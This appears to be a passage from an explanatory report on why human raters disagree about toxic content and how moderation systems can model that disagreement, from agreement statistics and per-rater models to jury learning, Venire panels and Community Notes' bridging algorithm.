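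## Why do raters disagree, and how much of the disagreement is error?

A record of removals usually shows only one moderator's decision, so it hides any disagreement. Moderators of a popular subreddit disagreed about 29% of removed posts, according to a study cited in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Some disagreement is error, such as a misplaced click, but the rest is sincere and would remain however carefully everyone worked.

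### Five causes

Suppose ten raters judge whether the cyclist's reply, "You absolute idiot. Never change," is toxic, and six say yes. The split could have several causes, and a platform can test for each.

| Cause | What might have happened | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A rater clicked the wrong button | Mix in posts with obvious answers, and look for very fast work |
| Inconsistency | A rater objects to "idiot" today but wouldn't tomorrow | Show the same person the same post again later |
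| Missing context | Some raters guessed that the two people were friends, and others that they were strangers | Show the whole conversation to half the raters, chosen at random |
| Vague instructions | Some raters took "toxic" to mean rude, and others took it to mean hurtful | Give half the raters detailed guidelines, or ask for reasons |
| Values or experience | Some raters think friends may insult each other in public, and others don't | See whether the split survives full context, clear instructions and repeated ratings |

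These tests can mislead. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger's experiment, but people who apply a rule may be setting aside opinions they still hold. Checks for careless work can also exclude sincere raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which presents ratings of chatbot safety, reports dropping 19 of the 123 raters who worked on one part of the data, for faults that included giving every conversation the same label. A person who objects to nothing would fail that check. Kumar's survey suggests that such people exist, since many participants would not have removed any of the 20 comments they saw.

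Raters can also report their own doubts. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) describes a tool that lets people mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. If most raters mark wide ranges, they find the post ambiguous, and more context may help. If they mark narrow ranges that are far apart, they disagree even though each is sure, so Chen has them discuss the case.

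Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a rating as a measurement with several sources of error:

rating = true label + difficulty of the post + the rater's usual tendency + momentary noise

In this version each post has one true label, so a rater who is always stricter than others is always wrong by some amount. Another version allows each person their own true label, so the same strictness may be part of a valid opinion. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical way to check which version fits a dataset better. They tried it on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a very different task from moderation. Even where the second version fits better, consistent strictness can be a mistake if the platform asked raters to apply a written rule.

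### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement, the share of posts on which raters give the same answer, is misleading when most posts are fine. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 posts:

| | Rater B: fine | Rater B: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fine | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: violation | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 posts, which sounds impressive. But each of them calls 90% of posts fine, so if they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said "fine" 81% of the time and both "violation" 1% of the time. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

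kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low score reflects a real problem. At least one rater flagged 15 of the posts, and they agreed on only five of those.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If each rater had called half the posts fine and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing a kappa from ordinary traffic with one from a dataset rich in violations is therefore risky.

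Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, including when some of them skip posts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. In the example, the observed disagreement is 10% and the expected disagreement is about 18%, so alpha is 0.45. Alpha can also give less weight to a disagreement between "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" than to one between "not at all toxic" and "extremely toxic".

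The subreddit's moderators had a kappa of 0.46, close to that of the invented pair. We can't tell from kappa alone why they disagreed. Ten raters who decide by coin toss and ten raters split into two firm camps of five would both have a kappa near zero. To distinguish random answers from stable disagreement, a platform has to ask the same people to rate the same items again.

### Separating stable views from noise

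Gordon and colleagues developed a method for this, which they call the disagreement deconvolution. They define a person's primary label for a post as the answer that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. Any other answer from that person is a flip. If p is the chance of a flip, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate r at which people contradict themselves is

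r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The researchers applied this to Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 repeat ratings. They estimated p separately for comments with different levels of disagreement, because people are less consistent when rating contested comments. For comments where 55–60% of ratings were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p was about 0.18.

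The next step is to correct the share of "toxic" ratings:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, this gives a corrected share of 0.65. Flips make people look more evenly divided than they are, but about 35% of people would still consistently disagree with the majority. But if only one rater in ten called a comment toxic, and p were 0.10 for that comment, the corrected share would be zero and the lone vote could be noise.

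Finally, the method grades a classifier against each person's estimated primary label instead of the majority label. Gordon and colleagues graded a hypothetical classifier this way, one that always predicts the majority label. The usual method would give that classifier a perfect score on every task.

| Task | Measure | Graded against individual ratings | After removing estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
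| Toxic comments | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For toxic comments, removing the flips recovered only about an eighth of the AUROC's drop from 1. Another way of estimating flips, which needs no repeat ratings, gave an AUROC of 0.81 and recovered just over a third of the drop. By either estimate, most of the drop came from disagreement that the method treats as stable.

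A real classifier for the same task scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against primary labels. Its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50 because many people who find a comment toxic are in the minority. The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 reported in the paper's summary is between a published model and the imaginary classifier.

Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of AUROC. A system that must make one decision per comment can't get higher accuracy than by siding with the majority each time. But a classifier could get a higher AUROC by scoring a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody finds toxic, because AUROC depends on how comments are ranked and the imaginary classifier treats these two alike.

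The method can also misjudge how much disagreement is error. Repeat ratings don't expose a person who consistently misreads the same slang or misunderstands the instructions. They also make someone who is honestly torn look careless. The researchers checked the method on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times, using each person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value based on those answers. Noise may therefore cause more than an eighth of the loss on toxic comments.

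### Experience and beliefs

Kumar and colleagues had five people rate each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same rating for only 15% of the comments.

That figure overstates how divided people are. It counts raters as disagreeing if one chose "slightly" and another "moderately", and the researchers deliberately included many comments like those that had divided raters in a pilot. They found widespread disagreement on only 7.5% of comments. One rating of "extremely toxic" and four of "not at all toxic" would be enough to meet their measure, so some of those cases could be the result of one rater's mistake.

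The researchers then estimated how a rater's traits affected the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant:

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
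| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 |

If 30% of otherwise similar raters call a comment toxic, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises the figure to 41%. There was no significant difference between women and men or between conservatives and liberals. The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, so they were not a representative sample of the US public. They also answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments, and the rating may have influenced what they remembered.

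An overall rate can hide differences that cancel out. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that American conservatives were less likely than liberals to rate posts hostile to Black people as racist or offensive, but more likely to find swearing offensive. In their larger group, 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with a person's average racism rating for the five posts hostile to Black people.

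| Belief | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free from restriction | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts. Black raters found them slightly more offensive, averaging 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59 for White raters. Raters' beliefs therefore predicted their ratings better than their race did.

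A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. They would account for less in single ratings, because averaging over five posts removes some of the noise. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The same beliefs predicted ratings of the posts hostile to Black people, but fewer of the links were statistically significant. Most moderation datasets resemble the second study, so their creators may not notice how much raters' beliefs matter.

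### Ratings of chatbot safety

One part of DICES, the chatbot dataset, allows cleaner comparisons because every rater judged every item. This part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters in the United States answered 16 questions about each one, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers counted a rater's overall judgement as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question. Among the 104 raters they kept, about 60% of the overall judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

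In-house safety experts also judged the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" for 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened for only 4%. Slips probably don't explain this, because random mistakes by 104 people mostly cancel out, and an accidental yes to any of 16 questions would have made the crowd seem stricter. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a fuller or stricter standard than the crowd understood.

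DICES also shows that different measures of agreement can rank groups differently. Among racial and ethnic groups, Latino and Latina raters agreed with each other most on a chance-corrected measure, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. A group can score high on the second measure just by calling nearly everything safe, like the two raters who each passed 90% of posts.

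### Raters in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions and collected at least three ratings from each region for each of 4,554 comments. They mostly chose comments that had divided earlier raters or that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

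Chance-corrected agreement was very low in all eight regions, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest. In six regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with people from other regions, but the difference was small. The researchers also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Agreement within those groups varied more than agreement within regions, from 0.07 to 0.18.

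Davani and colleagues list comments, including a complaint about transgender athletes, that most raters in four regions found offensive and most in the other four did not. These examples are weak evidence about any particular region, because with only three raters per region, the majority can easily be unrepresentative. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, the eight regions would split four against four 27% of the time.

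Raters could also answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. The difference is surprising because the comments were in English, and it may partly reflect how willing people are to admit confusion. The researchers left these answers out of their other analyses. A dataset without this option would instead record guesses that readers couldn't distinguish from opinions.

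### Do demographic groups explain the disagreement?

Several of these studies found average differences between demographic groups. It would be easy to conclude that a platform can predict a person's ratings from their age, race or gender, but the evidence for that is poor. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested the idea on 111,780 of Kumar's ratings. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.)

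The researchers' model had a separate component for each of 5,002 raters, trained on about 22 of that person's ratings on average. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random. For women, the F1 score, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic categories, was 0.62 whether the model used no groups, real groups or random groups. No attribute produced a significant improvement.

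That model had each person's ratings of other comments, so it could test only whether group membership added any information beyond them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets with 2,614 raters in total. The datasets included DICES and collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings.

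Adding raters' age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions somewhat for familiar raters, but barely for new ones. For familiar raters, adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more, and including the demographic details as well made no further difference.

To explain the gains, the researchers separated raters with common profiles from raters with unique ones, and found that the gains came mainly from those with unique profiles. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her, so the model could learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

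It is not fully settled whether demographic details help predict ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details improved predictions and raters' ID numbers made them worse. All the raters in the five datasets Orlikowski and colleagues used lived in the United States, so the results may not apply to differences between countries.

Real differences between groups can be nearly useless for predicting how an individual will rate a comment. Suppose 30% of people outside a group call a comment toxic, and 41% of people inside it do. The best guess for any one person is still "not toxic", whichever group they belong to. If the two groups are the same size, membership accounts for slightly more than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

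The same difference can still change the labels in a dataset. Suppose 45% of people outside the group call another comment toxic. If membership again multiplies the odds by 1.64, 57% of people inside the group would call it toxic. By majority vote, a large panel from outside the group would label the comment "not toxic", while a large panel from inside would label it "toxic". A platform therefore has good reason to recruit varied raters, but it can't assume that any one of them represents the views of a group.

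A platform can better predict what a person will object to by using some of that person's own ratings than by using their demographic group. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted Perspective's threshold for each participant, accuracy improved by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they adjusted it for each demographic group.

Demographics might matter more when posts attack the raters' own groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues expect. The comments in Kumar's study covered toxicity of every kind. Sap's results suggest that asking about beliefs would help even when the posts do target the raters' groups, since two people of the same race can hold opposite views about whether a post is racist.

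## What can a system do with disagreement besides following the majority?

If 60% of raters would remove a post and 40% would keep it, a classifier trained on majority labels learns to remove it, and the 40% have no influence. A platform could instead predict each rater's answer separately, choose whose answers count, send contested posts to several moderators, or act only when people who usually disagree give the same answer. All of these need more information than a majority label preserves, and someone must still decide how to turn several opinions into one action.

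### Predicting each rater

Majority labels can look inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult. Three people who object to the word judge the first post, and three who don't mind it judge the second. The majority labels contradict each other, and without a record of who rated each post, a classifier can't learn that the difference comes from the raters.

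Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that keeps track of who gave each label. A shared language model turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's predicted label. During training, the loss for a post includes only the raters who judged it, but every rating helps improve the shared language model. For a new post, the model predicts every rater's label and takes a majority vote.

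The researchers tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled these posts for hate speech, about 4,800 posts each on average. The table shows how well three kinds of model predicted the majority label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| A completely separate model for each rater | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
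| Shared model with an output layer for each rater | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The shared model did slightly better than the ordinary classifier and took only two minutes longer to train. But it gained precision and lost recall, so raising the ordinary classifier's threshold might have produced some of the same improvement. The completely separate models did worse than the ordinary classifier, probably because each one learned only from its own rater's labels.

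Predicting each rater's label may be more useful for finding contested posts. Davani and colleagues measured the variance of the predicted labels, which is 0 if all the raters are predicted to agree and 0.25 if they are predicted to split evenly. The variance averaged 0.05 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.17 when it didn't. A platform could therefore let software handle the posts with low variance and send the others to people, although the variance was also low for a few of the model's mistakes. However, a simpler model that predicted the amount of disagreement without predicting individual labels was about as good at finding contested posts.

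The simpler model can't identify who disagrees. With predictions for individual raters, a platform can change whose answers count, or how it combines them, without collecting new ratings.

### Raters who have labelled only a few posts

This approach needs many labels from each rater. Davani and colleagues also tried it on Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions, and it did worse than majority-label training on four of the six. Some raters had no examples of a particular emotion in their training data. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the approach did better on four of the six, though the differences were mostly within the variation between training runs.

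Moderation data can be even thinner. If 1% of posts break the standard, someone who rates 20 random posts has an 82% chance of seeing no violations. Leaving out people who rated few posts makes prediction easier, but it gives all the influence to those with the most time to rate.

Newer methods share information between raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement and found that the most successful models usually do this. One approach gives each rater a position in a shared space, so that the model can use the labels of people with similar habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and trains one output per group, which beat both majority-vote training and modelling each rater separately. But sharing can make the predictions for an unusual rater too similar to those for nearby raters, so it can hide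 the same unusual opinions that majority labels leave out.

The Learning With Disagreements competition is a public test of these methods. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams predicted how raters would divide, how each rater would answer, or both. The winning system was a fine-tuned language model whose prompt included as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit. Those answers improved its predictions a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference.

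Even so, predicting individual raters' answers was hard. On an irony dataset with 506 raters, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that simple guess. The winner did better on sarcasm, where its average error was 16% of the length of the rating scale, compared with 24% for the simple guess.

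None of the 2025 datasets came from moderation, although the 2023 edition had included hate speech and misogyny. Every rater in the 2025 test data had also appeared in training, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict new people's ratings, which Orlikowski and colleagues had found hard. The organisers wrote in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the earlier edition, that the usefulness of modelling individuals or groups needed more thought, and they repeated this in 2025.

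### Asking what the targeted group would say

When a post attacks a group, that group's members may be a small minority of the raters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that their judgement deserves special attention, because they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the post and names the group or groups it targets.
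2. A second model reads the post together with a description of a rater, and predicts that person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The description covers demographics, use of social media, experience of toxic posts and whether the rater considers them a problem.
3. The system averages the predicted ratings of raters who belong to the targeted group.

A platform could predict how the group targeted by a post would rate it, and send the post to a moderator if that rating is far from the majority's. On Kumar's toxicity ratings, the average error in predicting the targeted group's rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. But each comment had only about five raters, so a "group" rating could come from a single person.

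The system must also identify the right group. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the system had named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. It has no clear answer for a post that says one group is harming another, since both groups might consider themselves the target.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning individual raters' habits, as in Orlikowski's study. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions in Fleisig's data matched more than one person, and the researchers split the data by comment, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The model might therefore do worse with new raters.

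Adding either the survey answers or the demographics reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. A platform that doesn't want to ask raters about their sexuality or religion could get much of the benefit by asking what they think of toxic posts and which sites they use.

Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed, and say that predictions cannot replace recruiting more raters from the group. A cheaper and riskier approach is to tell a general language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by comparing the answers of 23 open models with the ratings of real people from each group. With no profile, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile tended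 to bring the answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially when the models judged offensiveness. Combining two traits in one profile made this worse.

In one example, four women rated a comment about politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a Llama model to answer as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, so its predictions left out most of the women's disagreement. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better, but a platform should compare a model's answers with those of real members of a group before using it to represent the group's views.

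### Choosing a jury

Instead of focusing on the targeted group, a platform can choose the whole mix of people whose judgement counts. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, a moderator describes a jury, usually of 12 people, by traits such as race, gender and politics. The system then decides about a post as follows:

1. It predicts how toxic each rater in the dataset would find the post, from 0 to 4.
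2. It fills the 12 seats at random with raters who match the description, and averages their predicted scores.
3. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages, and calls the post toxic if the median is at least 1, or "slightly toxic".

The predictions come from a model similar to those that recommend films. It learns one set of numbers for each rater and another for each group the rater belongs to, then combines them with numbers that represent the text. Nobody has rated a new post, so the jury model has to rely on the post's text, whereas a film service can usually use other viewers' ratings of a film.

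The system takes the median result of 100 juries, so a few unusual juries have little effect. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided the other way, so a moderator can see how much the result depends on chance. Neither feature helps if the model misjudges a whole group in the same direction.

On Kumar's ratings, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that used only the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and the full version reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual rater. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12. The full jury model reduced this to 0.65, close to its error for everyone else.

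#### How the mix changes the decision

Suppose people in one group would remove a post with probability 0.8, and people in another with probability 0.3. If the first group makes up 20% of the jury, the average is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

With a threshold of 0.5, the post stays up. If the first group has half the seats, the average is 0.55 and the platform removes the post, even though nobody's rating has changed. The platform removes the post once the first group has more than 40% of the seats. On a jury of 12, that takes five seats, which give an average of 0.51, while four give 0.47.

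Gordon and colleagues also built a tool that finds this tipping point by searching for a "counterfactual jury", the jury that would reverse the decision with the smallest change to the seats. It measures the size of a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares. If the first group started with two seats, the tool would report that the group needed three more. A moderator could then see whether a decision depended on one seat or would stay the same with almost any reasonable jury.

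#### What moderators chose

The researchers asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat service Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, the share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments had targeted.

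The chosen juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, and did so more often for divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time about a comment whose decision changed, and 37% of the time about the others.

The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing the jury, because the comparison also changed the model. When both systems predicted the average score of the same ten raters, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the ordinary classifier's was 0.41. The two systems would therefore have disagreed about some comments even if the moderators had copied the dataset's mix of people. Running the jury model twice, once with that mix and once with the moderators' choices, would have isolated the effect. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, since the platform was imaginary and had no community to ask.

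Limited data restricts which juries a platform can choose. The system does not fill a seat if too few raters match its description, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seats for this reason. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test data were conservative Hispanic men.

The model predicts each person's ratings separately and shows how members of a group differ, so it doesn't assume that they all think alike. But a moderator who reserves a seat for a Black woman may still expect her to represent Black women in general. In Sap's study, raters' beliefs predicted their judgements of racist posts better than their race did, so a racially diverse jury could still have nearly uniform opinions. A platform could instead assign seats by belief or experience if it had asked raters about them. For applying the cycling forum's unwritten standard, the most useful trait might be several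 years of membership.

### Sending contested posts to several moderators

The members of a predicted jury don't discuss the case or know that their votes were predicted. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses similar predictions to decide when real moderators should vote on a post. The tool is for Reddit, where one moderator usually handles each case. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions, told the researchers that moderators very rarely learn of each other's decisions. Two moderators could therefore enforce a rule differently for years without noticing.

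Venire learns from the team's past decisions. It gives a language model the text of a comment and the identity of a moderator, and the model predicts whether that person would remove the comment. This method needs only one past decision per comment, which is all that most moderation records contain. The tool recommends a panel when it predicts that less than 70% of the team would agree on a decision, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision a moderator has just made. Panel members vote without seeing which way the others voted, and the majority decides.

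The researchers first simulated this on Kumar's ratings. They used one rater's answer as the initial decision. If a comment went to a panel, they added a second rater's answer, and a third if the first two disagreed. They checked how often the result matched the majority of all five of the comment's raters.

Sending comments to a panel when the initial decision differed from the predicted majority worked much better than sending those with the most predicted disagreement, which did not make decisions more consistent. With the first method, sending just over 30% of comments to panels was almost as good as sending all of them. It would take 1.3 to 1.6 reviews per comment, compared with two to three if every comment had a panel.

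Panels help most when the team mostly agrees and the first moderator was in the minority. If 55% of a large team would remove a comment, one random moderator matches the majority 55% of the time and a panel of three does so 57% of the time, which is hardly worth the extra work. But if 80% of the team would remove a comment and the first moderator has kept it, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the next two moderators both vote to remove it, overturning a decision that would otherwise stand.

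If the team is evenly divided, a panel can't produce a consistent answer, but it can reveal that the team has a disagreement to settle. Choosing comments by predicted disagreement revealed these disagreements better than choosing them at random. Several moderators told the researchers that finding such cases could lead them to clarify a rule.

A second simulation was closer to real moderation. Thirty-four paid workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility, and the model was trained on 3,280 comments with one label each. This time, panels had to review about 60% of comments to come close to the benefit of reviewing them all. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would disagree, about the same as the workers themselves. A small volunteer team may not be able to convene panels for more than half its cases.

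Six moderators each spent about 20 minutes using the tool while pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. They started panels when they were unsure, and most also did so when the model disagreed with them. Four treated the model's agreement as a reason not to start one. Skipping panels saves work but could preserve the team's bad habits. If the team has always been too harsh on one kind of comment, the model will predict equally harsh decisions, and a new moderator who is also too harsh will see no reason to ask anyone else.

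Nobody tested Venire on a live community in this research. Moderators also worried about speed, because people may have stopped reading a post by the time three volunteers have voted on it.

### Rewarding agreement between camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that add context to a post, such as a correction with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. If a note gets that agreement, X displays it under the post and leaves the post up.

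With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint number, which can be positive or negative, and the product of the two raises the predicted rating when their signs match. The note term is the approval left after the model accounts for viewpoints. A note appears only if this term is high enough, and the threshold is about 0.40 in X's published description of its core model.

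The model finds the viewpoint numbers that best explain who liked which notes, without any labels for which camp people belong to. It also penalises large terms, and penalises the note term more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that the global mean and rater term add up to 0.4 for everyone. Ignoring the penalties, the model would treat two notes like this:

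| | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Widely liked note | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.45 |

If 90% of the raters belong to camp A, the partisan note has 90% approval overall and the other note has 85%. A majority vote would show both, and a ranking by popularity would put the partisan note first. Community Notes shows only the note that both camps like.

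Notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts, but they often come late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They estimated that a note reduced reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

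The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes written on X since 2021 never appeared publicly. Some of these were surely bad, so the figure doesn't measure how many useful notes the system blocked. Meta began testing its own notes system in the United States in 2025, starting from X's published algorithm.

The main objection is that agreement between camps is different from accuracy. If one camp rejects an accurate note because it is unwelcome, the note stays hidden, and this is most likely on the topics that divide people most. The method also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint, so it has the same problem with sparse data as the models of individual raters.

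A platform that used this method to remove posts would delete only what both camps found unacceptable. That would protect unpopular opinions from a hostile majority, but it would also leave up an attack on a small group whenever one camp saw the attack as ordinary politics. Fleisig and her co-authors would give the targeted group more influence in such cases.

### Choosing the rule

Better predictions would not remove the need to choose between these approaches. Take the earlier example again, with five of the 12 seats for the group whose members would each remove the post with probability 0.8 and seven for the group whose members would do so with probability 0.3. Even if these predictions are exactly right, the decision depends on the rule:

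| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the jurors' probabilities and remove above 0.5 | Remove (0.51) |
| Predict each juror's more likely vote, then count the votes | Keep (5 votes to 7) |
| Remove if most people in either group would | Remove |
| Remove only if most people in both groups would | Keep |

The third rule protects a group that others don't take seriously, but it also lets any group suppress criticism it dislikes. The fourth is close to the idea behind Community Notes. A platform could reasonably use different rules for different actions. For example, it could send a post to human review when either group objects and delete it without review only when both do.

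Xu and Jurgens describe the decision about whose perspectives to preserve as a choice of values. They found that most studies in this area report how accuracy differs between groups without defining a fair result. A platform could make its predictions equally accurate for every group and still give one group's opinions no weight.

Whoever chooses the jury can choose it to get a particular result. The counterfactual tool makes this easy because it shows which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and they recommend that organisations disclose the composition of their juries to the people affected. A platform could go further by committing to a composition before it sees how the jury would decide any disputed posts.

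## What mistakes do learned moderation systems make, and who bears them?

Some people bear far more of a moderation system's mistakes than others. People who write about being gay, or who write in a dialect the raters don't use, have harmless posts removed. The targets of politely worded hate get little protection. Better rating would prevent some of these mistakes, but several of the causes would remain even if every rater were careful and fair.

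### Harmless posts that mention a group

Jigsaw's early toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In a presentation published by Data Council, Jigsaw reported that "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

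In the researchers' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier trained on them can lower its loss by raising the score whenever the word appears, and the training data contain too few harmless uses to correct this. The classifier would have learned this pattern even if the raters had judged every comment correctly. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) points out that raters' prejudices and the way researchers select comments can produce the same bias.

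Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to make those words no more common in toxic text than in text generally. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences that put different identity words into the same templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". The differences between words in how often the classifier flagged harmless sentences shrank by 29% in total, so most of the bias remained. AUROC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

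Who is harmed by such a bias depends on how the platform uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, it removes comments by people who write about being gay. But Dixon and colleagues note that if moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than others.

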